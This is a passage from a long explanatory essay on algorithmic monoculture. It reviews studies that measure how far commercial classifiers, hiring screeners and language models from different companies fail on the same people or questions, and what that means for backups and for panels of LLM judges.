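where e₁ to eₖ are the systems' error rates. If three lenders' models are each wrong on 10% of applicants, independence predicts that all three will be wrong on 0.1%. If they are all wrong on 2%, homogenization is 20. A value of 1 matches independence.

The team used this measure to test its "component-sharing hypothesis" that decision-makers who share data or models produce more homogeneous outcomes. On standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so an auditor who compared only failure rates between groups could miss much of it.

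In these experiments, the team adapted one foundation model to several vision or language tasks and checked whether the resulting systems failed the same people. The results were mixed, and the amount of overlap depended on the adaptation method. This makes sense if adaptation determines which of the foundation model's features a system uses. It also fits the earlier finding that fine-tuned copies of one model differed much more when their final layers started from different random values. Knowing that two products share a foundation model is therefore not enough to predict how much their errors overlap.

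### Commercial systems and the people they fail

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the same comparison to products from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. It used an existing audit that had run three commercial systems on each of eleven datasets every year from 2020 to 2022. The systems recognised facial expressions, recognised spoken commands, or classified text as positive or negative.

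On all eleven datasets, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The table shows five of these datasets. Its last three columns are calculated from the published error rates.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong, observed | All wrong, if independent | Homogenization | Best system's errors that both others share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
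| AFNET (faces) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 5.6 | 64% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 4.9 | 59% |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.001% | about 200 | 13% |
| WAIMAI (reviews) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 | 59% |
| IMDB (reviews) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3.0 | 32% |

Homogenization is by far the highest on AMNIST, even though that is where the other two systems would be most useful as backups. When error rates are tiny, their product is even smaller, so a few shared failures produce a very large ratio. The last column is more useful for choosing a backup. Across the eleven datasets, the all-wrong rate was often about half the best system's error rate, so when the best system failed a user, there was often a roughly even chance that the other two failed as well.

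Toups and colleagues also checked who benefited when a system improved. They looked at every case where one system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. Of the inputs that system had previously got wrong, 27% were also misclassified by both other systems, but those inputs made up only 10% of its corrections.

Amazon's system cut its error rate on WAIMAI by 2.5 percentage points from 2020 to 2021, a net gain of 303 reviews. It corrected its errors on 78 reviews that Baidu's and Google's systems both got wrong, but it made new errors on 78 others that both were already getting wrong, so the number of reviews that all three misjudged didn't fall. About 65% of Amazon's corrections were on reviews that both rivals already got right, as one would expect if the easiest mistakes to fix are those that other vendors have already fixed. One vendor's error rate can therefore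 fall without helping the people whom every vendor fails.

Shared components might explain these joint failures, but so might differences in how hard the inputs are. Toups and colleagues calculate that a simple difficulty model fits the data if roughly a quarter of inputs are about 3.5 times as hard as average, values they consider quite extreme. With those values, three otherwise independent systems would all fail nearly eleven times as often as the product rule predicts. On face images labelled by ten people, joint failures were more common where the labellers disagreed, but all three systems also failed on some images that nearly everyone labelled the same way.

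They also compared two skin-cancer models with two dermatologists on 656 images. Where both dermatologists were right, the two models failed together about as often as independence predicts. The dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did. But the models' joint failures varied with skin tone in a way that the dermatologists' didn't. Both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independence predicts on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. Training sets with too few images of dark skin could produce this pattern, though the study didn't test that.

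For the commercial products, nobody outside the companies could separate the two explanations. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Toups said the team knew nothing about the training data or models behind these products.

The apparent amount of homogenization also depends on the choice of null model. Toups and colleagues use independence as their null model because what counts as a hard case depends on who is judging. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, finds that apparent excess agreement can almost disappear under a different null model, and that it depends on which models and questions the analyst includes. An applicant whom every lender refuses is no better off if the cause is the difficulty of the case. But the cause matters to a lender looking for a better backup, because a vendor with different data can fix a gap in shared data more easily than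 it can judge an inherently uncertain case.

### Fifty language models on the same decisions

The systems that Toups and colleagues studied predate today's language models. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 open and commercial language models on six prediction tasks, with four variations of the prompt, to learn which of two worries was better founded. One is monoculture, which could leave some people refused everywhere. The other is *multiplicity*, in which equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's outcome depends on which one a decision-maker chooses.

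The models resembled one another, but it was rare for a person to have no recourse with any of them. Changing the prompt made even a single model's predictions vary somewhat. Two lenders who license the same language model but write their own prompts may therefore make slightly different mistakes.

This is less at odds with the commercial results than it looks, because the all-wrong rate can only fall as a group grows, and it can fall a long way even when the models share a weakness. Suppose each model has a 90% chance of misjudging a certain kind of applicant, independently of the others. Three models would all misjudge such an applicant 73% of the time, but fifty would do so only 0.5% of the time. The study's published code, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, selects models whose accuracy is within 0.05 of the best, so the number of models it compares can vary by task. Most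 loan applicants will try only a few lenders, so the similarity between models is probably a better guide to their risk than the all-wrong rate for a large group.

### One vendor, 156 employers

Employers share even more when they hire the same vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants using online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

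For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random profiles in the pymetrics database, so most positions didn't share one common model. But 12 of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so several employers could receive the results of someone who played badly once. Also, 42 models served more than one company, and an applicant refused by one of those companies was certain to be refused by the others using the same model.

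Among people who applied to ten positions, the vendor's models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8%. If every position independently rejected that share of applicants, all ten would reject only about one applicant in 6,000. This comparison is crude because some positions are more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more universal rejection than chance would produce. When they ran every applicant through every model, they found that each applicant would have received at least one recommendation. But to guarantee a universal rejection rate below 0.1%, applicants would have needed to apply to 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

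The records don't show who would have done the job well, so these rejections may not be errors. Bommasani and colleagues contrast them with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. There, the rate of universal rejection was very close to what independent decisions would produce. The contrast may exaggerate the effect of the shared vendor, because researchers in such experiments usually invent applications of similar quality, while real applicants differ in ways that many employers would notice.

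### How a better shared ranking can lower total quality

Relying on one vendor can hurt employers as well as applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own reviewer or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either reviewer, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the reviewers make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

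Suppose there are three candidates. Ana is outstanding, and the other two are ordinary and equally good. The total quality of the firms' hires then depends on whether either firm hires Ana.

| Ana's place in the ranking | A firm's own reviewer | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 65% |
| Second | 20% | 20% |
| Third | 20% | 15% |

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires Ana whenever it ranks her first or second, which is 85% of the time. If both use their own reviewers, the firm that goes first hires her 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it hires an ordinary candidate, and the second firm's reviewer has an independent chance to choose Ana. That reviewer ranks her above the one remaining candidate 70% of the time (the 60% when she is first, plus half of the 20% when she is second). The probability that one of the firms hires Ana is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7,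 or 88%. The less accurate reviewers do better together because the second can correct the first one's mistake.

Yet each firm has a reason to choose the algorithm. These are a firm's chances of hiring Ana, averaged over going first and second:

| | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 44% | 42.25% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 42.5% |

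Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring Ana instead of 44%. The candidates haven't changed, so the loss doesn't require a distribution shift.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must be better, on average, than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires last must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Then, however accurate the reviewers are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though their combined results would be better if both used the reviewers.

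The loss can be small. In one example with three candidates and normally distributed errors, total quality is about 4% lower. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing an algorithm is still worthwhile if it is much more accurate, and under one standard model of ranking errors, only accuracy matters, not whether firms share the algorithm. With 15 candidates and another kind of error, the second firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. The result is a good reason to doubt that the most accurate product is always the best one for everyone to buy, but it doesn't show that sharing usually lowers quality.

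### What a vendor can guarantee with one dataset

Sometimes only one good dataset exists. Cohen and colleagues ask whether a developer can still use it to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. The answer depends on whether the errors come from the data or from chance in training.

If a whole group is missing from the data, training more models doesn't help. In the seasonal-worker example, it takes about 4,600 records to lower the chance of missing the group to 1%, and about 6,900 to lower it to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data. The amount of data must grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to guarantee that the probability of all the models failing on a particular person is at most γ.

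One remedy is to train each model on a separate part of the data. If a model trained on a random sample misjudges a particular applicant with probability q, then k models trained on separate samples of that size all misjudge the applicant with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.1 and three models, that is one in a thousand. But each model sees less data, so it is likely to be less accurate. Cohen and colleagues cite a result showing that splitting can still be worthwhile for two models. Its bound on how often both models fail is lower, by a logarithmic factor, than the worst-case error of one model trained on all the data and used twice. The result assumes that the labels are correct and that some rule available to the models fits them perfectly. Loan records are unlikely to meet these conditions.

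The alternative is to train every model on all the data and change only the random seed, which controls the chance elements in training. This works if the errors come mainly from the seed. Cohen and colleagues make that precise with *pointwise replicability*: when two training runs use the same seed but different samples, they must give the same answer about any particular person with probability at least 1 − ρ. If q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset, the chance that all k models fail on that person is at most

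(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and three models, the limit is 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. The consistency requirement makes answers depend little on the sample, so the remaining errors depend mostly on the seed, and a new seed gives a new chance to be right. But training models that meet this requirement takes a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting the dataset unless the developer needs replicability for another reason. Ordinary networks lack this guarantee. Among the ImageNet models described earlier, those that differed only in their random starting values had the most similar errors.

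All these guarantees assume that future applicants come from the same source as the training data. A vendor could split twenty years of loan records into three parts and train a model on each, but if no recession occurred in those twenty years, none of the models would have been trained on data from one.

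## Shared mistakes among language models from different companies

Many lenders will never train their own language model. They will license a model from one company and keep another company's as a backup. Researchers have compared hundreds of language models to see whether they make the same mistakes, almost always on fixed sets of test questions. These comparisons show how much the models' mistakes overlap in general, but they don't test models before and after conditions change, so they can't show whether the overlap grows.

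### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' recorded answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Most questions on the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, have ten options, while those on HELM, a Stanford project, have four. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

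| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs that matched more often than that | 100% | 97.5% |

Some pairs were nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Either model would therefore be nearly useless as a backup for the other. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. Such close agreement seems more likely to come from a shared component or a mistake in the leaderboard's records than from separate models that happened to converge.

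To see which pairs agreed most, the team ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others fixed. The table shows how many percentage points each trait added to the rate of matching wrong answers.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not tested |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

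Accurate models tended to choose the same wrong answers even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. These effect sizes are less certain than the small published error margins suggest, because the 60,726 pairs of Hugging Face models all come from the same 349 models.

One pair of models can make more similar mistakes than another pair, yet give the same wrong answer less often. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on the same 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, or 15% of all questions. Two strong models might both be wrong on only 8% and give the same wrong answer on three quarters of those, or 6% of all questions, so they would mislead a user together less than half as often as the weak models.

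A firm that cross-checks one model against another will miss the questions on which both give the same wrong answer. For an otherwise average pair from different companies, these made up about 24% of the questions that at least one model got wrong, and the figure was almost the same on both leaderboards. Comparing the two models' answers would reveal the other three quarters or so. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

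### Twenty models screening résumés

The team also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions. People rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by the same criteria, and the team treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. On average, the errors of two models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Coming from the same company added only 0.02, which wasn't statistically significant. Some of the correlation probably comes from errors in the human ratings, because if a person rated a résumé too harshly, every model would appear to overrate it.

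Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that all advertise the same job and each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same people. Using only the newest model from each company, or only one company's models, excluded somewhat more people than using a random selection of models, but far fewer than using one model everywhere. Random ranking is a harsh comparison, though, because some applicants are a poor fit for the job and accurate rankings would exclude them too.

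In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one offer. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same one, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory would suggest. They did best with the newest model from each AI company, even though those models were more alike than randomly selected ones, so accuracy mattered more than variety.

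The applicants who found jobs did better under a single model because favoured applicants received many offers and could choose among them. A single model also made sending many applications less useful. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

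Error consistency, the measure that Geirhos and colleagues used for image classifiers, treats two models as alike whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend it with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which uses the probability that each model gives to each option:

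CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Observed agreement is the average chance, over all questions, that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For one question, that chance is the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, added up over all the options.

Expected agreement is what independent models of the same quality would show. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and each question has n options, then

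expected = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models choose the right answer. The second is the chance that both choose the same wrong answer, assuming that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. As with error consistency, a score of 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement.

Suppose two models answer two questions with four options each. On the first, both assign 100% probability to the right answer. On the second, each assigns 20% to the right answer and 80% to one wrong option. They can make the same mistake only if they favour the same wrong option.

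| | Same wrong option | Different wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the first question | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement on the second question | 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Observed agreement | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Expected agreement | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| CAPA | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Error consistency | 1 | 1 |

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA was higher among more accurate models on both benchmarks, and in all 14 subjects of one of them.

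Grouping questions by how many models answered them correctly, to test whether difficulty explained the rise in similarity with accuracy, made little difference, and similarity rose only slightly on the hardest questions. The rise with accuracy was steeper among models that had gone through *instruction tuning*, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, perhaps because companies tune their models on similar examples. The transformer model Falcon3 had a CAPA score of 0.04 with Llama 3.1 before instruction tuning and 0.17 after.

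Part of that jump may come from greater confidence, since CAPA depends on the probabilities models assign to each answer. Two identical models that always assign 40% probability to the right answer and 20% to each of three wrong answers would have a score of 0. If tuning makes models more confident, their score can rise even when they choose the same answers as before. Greater confidence can't fully explain why scores rise with accuracy, because Goel and colleagues also found that rise when they counted only each model's top answer.

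The paper concludes that switching from transformers to Mamba may not make models different enough, but its results are more encouraging than that. Falcon's Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral models as Falcon's transformer was, both before and after tuning. However, the paper tested only one Mamba design.

### Tempting wrong answers

Neither study's estimate of chance agreement accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. Suppose that, among models that miss a four-option question, 75% choose one wrong option, 15% another and 10% the third. Two of these models, choosing independently, would pick the same wrong option about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²). The average rate on HELM is also about 60%, so tempting options could produce it without any special link between the models.

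Jo, with Manish Raghavan and Nikhil Garg, who also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, tested this objection by adding item difficulty to the null model. They borrowed a formula from educational testing:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, and aᵢ indicates how well the item separates strong models from weak ones. The team treated every option of every question as a separate item. A model is scored as correct on a wrong option if it doesn't choose that option, so a tempting wrong option counts as a hard item. They then subtracted the predicted chance of being correct from each actual result and measured how strongly these differences were correlated between models.

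On both leaderboards, most of the excess correlations shrank considerably, and for some pairs the correlation went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues' check on difficulty doesn't rule out this explanation, because it measured the difficulty of each question as a whole. A question of average difficulty can still have one wrong option chosen by nearly every model that gets the question wrong.

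Models may also give matching answers because of guessing habits. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. However, the pattern depended on one very small model, so it probably explains little of the agreement among strong models.

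### How a uniform group hides its similarity

Jo's second experiment shows why a correlation near zero doesn't prove independence. The team applied the same method to OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess correlation, even though these models presumably share much of their design and training. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as the team added other companies' models.

This happens because the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. Suppose five models from one company all miss a question because they learned from the same faulty source. If an analyst studies only those five, the question looks very hard. Adding twenty models from other companies, fifteen of which answer correctly, makes the question look fairly easy, since 60% of the models now get it right. Five independent models of average ability would all miss such a question only about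 1% of the time, so the company's shared mistake becomes visible.

The same thing happened with models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty random forests, an older type of model, seemed unrelated when the team analysed them alone, but related when it added other types of model to the comparison.

A flexible enough null model can also account for any similarity between models. Jo proves that for every pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden factors would make the models look independent. As the team allowed for more separate kinds of ability, the leftover correlation approached zero on both leaderboards. Analysts therefore have to decide in advance what a null model may account for.

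The HELM models may make mistakes independently once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be so alike that their shared mistakes look like difficulty. Both explanations fit the same right and wrong answers, so researchers would need other evidence to decide between them, such as how well people do on the same questions or what happens when a developer changes the training data. The Hugging Face results are clearer. Those models formed two clusters, which matched their makers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects, and Jo concludes that some monoculture exists there.

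*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* supports the view that question difficulty doesn't fully explain shared mistakes. It compares each pair of models with the wrong answers that 36 other models gave to the same question, so a wrong option that most models choose doesn't make the pair look unusually similar. To measure how differently two models write, it checks how much better their replies to open-ended prompts compress together than apart, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, even after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Because the baseline comes from the other models, this method can find similarities between particular models but can't detect a mistake common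 to all 38.

### What matters for a backup

A lender needs to know how often both models fail together before it relies on a backup, whether the cause is shared training data or hard cases.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why choosing models from different families may do little to reduce that rate. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims. To get each model's verdict, they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. If two probes each accept a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, then

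P(both accept a false claim) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs.

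Under the formula, improving the probes' accuracy can reduce joint failure more than lowering the correlation between their errors. With p = 20% and ρ = 0.36, both probes accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Cutting ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while cutting p to 15% with ρ still at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. A lender would therefore do better to measure how often its actual pair fails together on its own kind of cases than to assume that using models from two companies protects it.

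### Why capable models might converge

The most obvious explanation is overlapping training text, and a more capable model may learn the misconceptions in that text more thoroughly. Similar post-training could add shared habits, as the steeper trend among instruction-tuned models suggests. *Distillation*, or training on another model's outputs, may also contribute. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to avoid this problem, but some of those models could still have been distilled from another company's.

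Errors in the answer key could also make good models look more alike. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions, and two models each answer 5% of questions incorrectly, independently of each other. Both are actually wrong on only 0.25% of questions. But on most questions with a bad key, both give the right answer and are marked wrong. More than 80% of their apparent joint errors would then be identical, even though the models share no weakness. This effect grows as models become more accurate.

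At least one study suggests that errors in answer keys aren't the main cause of shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough estimates of quantities, without giving them answer options. Errors by different models had a correlation of 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, and removing those items changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. Models from the same family didn't make distinguishably more similar errors than other models did. This points toward causes that affect models from all companies, such as similar training text or features of the questions.

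Leading commercial models show a similar overlap in errors when they forecast events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models might already have seen. But if an error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, surprising events push every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction. For example, two people who forecast a 50% chance of heads on every coin toss would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

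### Similar on the inside

A more ambitious explanation is that capable models come to represent the world in the same way. A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that these representations converge as models improve, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. If so, models from different companies could end up similar simply because they all represent the same world.

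Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent similarity between models came from how researchers had measured it. Two unrelated models can score as more similar when they represent each input with a longer list of numbers, or when researchers search many layers for the best match, which favours deeper models. To correct for both effects, the team repeatedly shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their captions, and measured how much similarity remained by chance.

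After the correction, a standard measure of the overall arrangement of representations no longer rose steadily with model size, and its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But better language models still matched image models more closely on which items are near neighbours, and that correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

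Even that agreement may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared an image model and a language model on increasingly large collections of captioned images. The two models shared 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 images, but 0.8% in one of 15 million. In a small collection, any other car may be the closest match to a picture of a car. In a large one, the image model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks one of the same make. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement as the collection grew, and those pairs are the more relevant comparison for language models from different companies.

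Two replies argue that convergence may go further than Gröger and colleagues think. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length. Better models' networks shared more connections, which the team takes as evidence of global convergence, though exact distances agreed much less. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) respond that about 88% of the shared connections join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the network adds little new evidence. But they also find that the correction for searching through layers can remove a rising trend. When they compared fixed layers, the trend kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question.

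None of these four studies tests whether similar representations lead to the same mistakes. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, examined this more directly with 16 language models from eight families and 800 reasoning problems. Representations were more similar on problems that most models failed (averaging 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on those that most solved (0.83), although the reverse was true for mathematics. But pairs of models that gave different answers had more similar representations (0.95) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.91), which suggests that similarity does not explain joint failure. Similarity was high while the models processed a question (0.88) and much lower in the layers after they had settled on an answer (0.27).

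These scores come from a kind of measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, and each difficulty group contained only about 200 problems, which makes inflation more likely. Untrained models with random settings scored higher (0.86) than trained ones (0.61). A simple count of shared neighbours also showed more similarity on hard problems, so the finding doesn't rest entirely on the doubtful measure. Still, similar representations appear to be a poor predictor of whether two models will give the same answer.

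Gorbett and colleagues also trained probes to read verdicts from the models' internal activity, which provides another check on the link between representations and mistakes. Errors in the probes' verdicts had an average correlation of 0.28 between models, compared with 0.25 for errors in the models' written verdicts. Two probes accepted the same false claim 9% of the time, compared with 13% for two models answering in writing, but only because the probes were more accurate.

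## How often every model in a group fails at once

Error rates and pairwise error correlations determine how often two models both fail, but not how often three or more all fail at once. A lender that keeps two backups behind its main model needs to know how often all three are wrong together, and it can't work that out by comparing the models in pairs.

### Three models with the same pairwise figures

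Suppose the three lenders' models all judge the same 1,000 applicants. Each model misjudges 100 of them, and each pair of models has 30 of those errors in common. Independent errors would give each pair 10 in common, so every pair has an error correlation of 0.22. Two quite different patterns fit these figures:

| | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's errors | 100 | 100 |
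| Errors common to each pair | 30 | 30 |
| Applicants misjudged by exactly one model | 210 | 120 |
| Applicants misjudged by exactly two | 0 | 90 |
| Applicants misjudged by all three | 30 | 0 |
| Majority vote wrong | 30 | 90 |

In the first pattern, C's model is useless as a second backup because it misjudges every applicant that A's and B's models both misjudge. In the second, C's model judges all of those applicants correctly, but a majority vote does worse than in the first because two wrong models are enough to make the vote wrong. Which pattern is safer therefore depends on whether the lenders vote or have some way to tell which model is right.

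Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a starker example in which three models are each wrong half the time and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. All three may still be wrong together on a quarter of inputs or on none, compared with an eighth if their errors were fully independent.

### The effective number of models

Researchers often summarize pairwise correlations as an *effective number of models*, the number of independent models that would give as much information as the correlated group. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for respondents who resemble one another.

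Score each model 1 when it is wrong on a question and 0 when it is right, then average the scores of all k models. With independent models, this average stays fairly steady from question to question. Correlated errors make it swing more, and the formula finds how many independent models would produce swings of the same size:

1. Let each model's score have variance v and each pair of models have error correlation r, so that each pair's covariance is rv.
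2. The sum of the k scores has variance kv + k(k − 1)rv.
3. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average, v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.
4. The average of n independent models has variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Dividing the top and bottom by k turns this into 1 / (r + (1 − r)/k), which approaches 1/r as the group grows but never exceeds it. If r is 0.25, for example, twelve models count as 3.2, and no group, however large, can count as more than 4.

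This figure measures only how much the average error varies. In the lenders' example, both patterns give 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.22), or about 2.1 models, although the all-wrong rate is 3% in one and zero in the other.

### Nine judges that count as two

Developers often use language models to judge the output of other AI systems, and many have a panel of models vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each item, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every item, and their most common label served as the right answer. The main test had 1,000 items, drawn equally from those on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot.

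Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Five of the judges are equivalent to 1.96 independent judges, and all nine are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.56.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. Independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on about one item in 25,000. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong label. If each had picked at random between the two wrong labels, all nine would have agreed on about one item in 256.

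The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94%. On two other sets of items, the vote was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best judge, though nobody could have identified that judge without the right answers.

Rewording the prompt hardly changed the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16, so choosing a backup model carefully could still make a large difference.

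To test whether difficult items explained the shortfall, Kohli measured difficulty by how much the hundred people disagreed on each item. Kohli then sorted the items into three groups by disagreement and simulated the judges voting independently within each group. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point shortfall, or 13.5% with ten groups.

That is weak evidence against difficulty as an explanation, because in the simulation all items in a group are equally hard for a given judge, apart from differences between labels, and people may agree easily about an item that most models misread. Of the 51 all-wrong items, 36 came from the third on which people disagreed most, so difficulty for people did play some part. The right answer to some of these is doubtful. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer. As in the dispute over the multiple-choice leaderboards, the result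 depends on how the analyst defines difficulty.

Kohli also estimates that a panel of people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the models. The simulation behind this estimate draws ten labels per item from the pool of a hundred and treats the people who gave them as interchangeable strangers. Colleagues with similar training might share more mistakes. The comparison also favours people because their most common label defines the right answer, so a misconception held by most people can never count as an error.

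### Larger and stronger panels

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three tasks. By Kohli's measure, they count as 2.0 to 2.2 judges, so having more than three times as many judges brought no visible gain. The figure depends on what counts as an error. When Li and colleagues compared the judges' labels with the full spread of human labels instead of a single right answer, one measure gave 2.3 to 3.8 judges and another 4.2 to 6.5.

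Small models can have less correlated errors. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges chose the better of two responses, with an average error correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5. The ten judges were really five small open models, each with two prompts. The researchers then compared several groups on the same 400 choices:

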